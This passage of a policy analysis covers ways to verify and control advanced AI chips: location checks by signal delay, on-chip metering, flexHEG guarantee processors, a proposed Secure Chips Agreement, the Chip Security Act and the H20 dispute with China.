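Ansari rates 20 methods by how ready they are. "Deployable" methods have working systems or prototypes, "near-term" ones need engineering but no new research, and those that need research have no working prototype. The ratings are one engineer's judgement of published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Readiness |
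|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whether declared chips are present and intact | Undeclared sites; what happens between visits | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a large site does | Whether the site trains AI or models the climate | Deployable for rough estimates |
| Workload classification | Whether a customer is training AI | Disguised or divided jobs | Deployable if the operator cooperates |
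| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Chips that nobody reports | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance | Its exact position, user or purpose | Near-term in software; stronger versions need research |
| Metering on the chip | How much calculation it has done | What the calculation was for | Needs research |
| Proof of training | That a model came from the declared training run | Other runs that the developer kept secret | Needs research |
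| Tamper-evident "guarantee" hardware | That a chip has kept to agreed rules | Anything about chips without the hardware | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | That all of them consented | Runs on chips outside the system | Speculative |

### Location checks by signal delay

Satellite navigation signals are easy to fake and too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative is to time a message. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

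maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay between a chip and a server allows for at most 150 kilometres between them. Suppose a buyer has registered a chip as being in Johor, Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
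| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby parts of Indonesia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | Much of South-East Asia, but not Hainan or mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Any of these places, or Shanghai |

Signals in ordinary glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a chip in Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer. An inspector who wants proof should still assume the full speed of light, because radio links come close to it. A chip diverted from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late, not a few microseconds late as Belfield writes, since light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond. A delay that long is easy to measure over an ordinary internet connection.

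The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Shanghai cannot be made to appear to be in Johor. Extra delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is itself a warning sign, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. But a busy network also slows replies, so a slow reply does not prove that anyone has moved the chip. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

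A smuggler could fake a chip's location by extracting its secret key and putting the key in another device near the server. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Early estimates of the cost of location verification were very low. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled to China or only switched off, and the paper recommends physical inspections to follow up leads.

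### Hardware that measures and enforces

A chip could also keep a record of its own work. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. If nobody renewed the allowance, the blocks would stop the chip from working. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. However, Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for defences against an attacker who reads their secrets from tiny changes in power use.

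A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It places a second, "guarantee" processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if someone opens it. This processor would monitor all the data entering and leaving the chip. It could certify to an inspector, without revealing the model, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. It could also block any job that broke the rules.

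A government with a specialised laboratory could probably get past any enclosure. Ansari thinks enclosures don't have to prevent this, because opening and altering chips one at a time is too slow and costly to do to thousands of them, and inspectors could find the damage later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly uses seals to reveal interference with nuclear material. A state could do more harm by corrupting the design or the factory, so that every chip had the same hidden flaw.

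Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chip companies had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's study came out, the hardware would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes using these tools in a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that regulate large training runs and let a new International AI Agency check that they do. The agreement would not cover other chips. Belfield and colleagues estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up fewer than one in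 400,000 of all chips.

A country that accepted the limits would get a steady supply of chips and some assurance that its competitors were under the same rules. A country that broke them would keep its old chips but lose access to new ones, which would put it behind within a few years. Belfield would introduce the scheme in stages:

1. Companies record each chip in a registry.
2. Auditors check at random that it is where the registry says, and hold its last recorded owner responsible if it is not.
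3. Makers build location checks and other security features into new chips.
4. Members stop selling to countries outside the inspection system.

Only the last stage turns an export control into an agreement about AI. The agreement would give China a way to earn more chips, whereas under current American rules no promise about AI safety would entitle it to them. Some supporters of security features would not offer China this. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes giving companies that add such features easier access to many markets, but not to China or Russia, because those governments might defeat the features.

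Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that, like the nuclear treaty, it could unfairly allow some countries a technology while denying it to others. The offer also seems better suited to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates than to China. Beijing left most of its licensed H200s in Hong Kong in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology saw no sign that the chance to buy them was changing China's push for its own chips. Beijing might value assurance about American AI projects more than the chips, but only if inspectors could enter American data centres too.

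### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

The main objection to building inspection into chips is that a device designed to enforce one country's controls will look like a weapon to the other. China raised this objection on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator as saying that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The regulator relied on these experts' claims rather than on a device its own engineers had found. It also had a commercial motive, since doubts about the H20 helped Huawei.

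But the suspicion was plausible. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The officials were looking for smugglers, and they put the trackers in the shipments, not in the design of the chips, but a Chinese buyer could still reasonably ask what else American officials might hide.

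In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asked at the time whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. A House committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes that version's list of acceptable mechanisms, which includes software, hardware and periodic audits of the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, rightly notes that "periodic" audits do not have to be random, so a smuggler might know when to put the chips back.

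Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund paper supporting the bill of that name, responds that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the wording it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism such as a kill switch, which does not stop a company from adding one or an agency from asking for one later.

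The industry also doubts that the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the checks. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing, but his account fits the published research better than the association's statement.

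According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the act was not yet law on 9 December 2026, but its chip-tracking requirements were in the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so the requirements will probably take effect in some form.

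The act is a flawed model for an agreement because it covers only chips that leave the United States. American officials would learn where China's imported chips are, while Chinese officials would learn nothing about American ones. Location checks could also become harder to include in a treaty if the act makes buyers associate them with American enforcement. But the act would pay for the first large trial of the technology, which any treaty would need.

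### Hardware that both sides could trust

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest several ways to overcome this distrust. Engineers could publish the whole design, as some existing security-chip projects do, so that anyone could search it for backdoors. Publication alone may not be enough, because a skilled designer can hide a weakness in a published design. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency did this with an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie still expect engineers could adapt existing designs for the software and the guarantee processor's logic, which are easier to check. The enclosure is harder to check afterwards, so the two sides may need to design it together and justify each choice to the other.

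A sound design does not help if the factory builds something different, so inspectors from both sides could watch production, send finished devices to randomly chosen laboratories and take a sample apart. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices, by the same formula used for missing chips.

Countries that cannot work together even this closely could each make their own guarantee processor. Every AI chip would contain one from each country and would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese processor had the same one. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps an American one inside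 a Chinese one.

This is the best answer to the H20 problem because neither country has to believe the other. A guarantee processor is also much simpler than an AI chip, so Chinese factories could probably make one with the machines they have. But no government has tried this approach yet, and unpublished work with Chinese engineers might need an American export licence.

Even with trustworthy hardware, governments would have to agree on who may switch chips off. If a processor only reports violations, each government can decide how to respond, but a processor that can disable chips gives whoever controls it power over another country's economy. China would be unlikely to give the United States that power, no matter how open the design was. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring several governments to approve changes to the rules, but giving each one a veto could prevent the system from keeping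 up with new dangers.

### When China makes its own chips

Belfield's plan assumes that the United States and its allies make all the best chips and can therefore decide what goes into them. In 2024, Belfield cited assessments that China was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency. Huawei's output in 2026 has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, but an inspector could no longer ignore it. If Huawei hid a tenth of one year's production, it could equip another site the size of Horinger with chips that appear in no American registry and contain no American device. The smuggled chips already in China are a similar problem, because their owners would be unlikely to declare them without a promise of amnesty.

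Ansari estimates that chipmaking will remain concentrated until between 2032 and 2036. Enforcement hardware might be in wide use by 2031 to 2034, which leaves little or no time to spare. These dates are rough, and Epoch AI's expectation that Huawei will still be three to four years behind in 2030 fits the later ones better. Export controls may also end the concentration sooner. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation. If that is right, Washington's controls are reducing the influence over chip supply that it would need for an agreement like Belfield's.

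Verification is possible even for chips made in China. Advanced chip factories are few, large and visible from space, and most of their critical machines came from companies such as ASML that know what they sold. Inspectors could count chips leaving SMIC's factories much as they would at TSMC's. But they would need Beijing's permission, so China would have to help write the rules instead of accepting them as a condition of sale. Such an agreement would be harder to reach than Belfield's, but China would have more reason to follow rules that also applied to American data centres.
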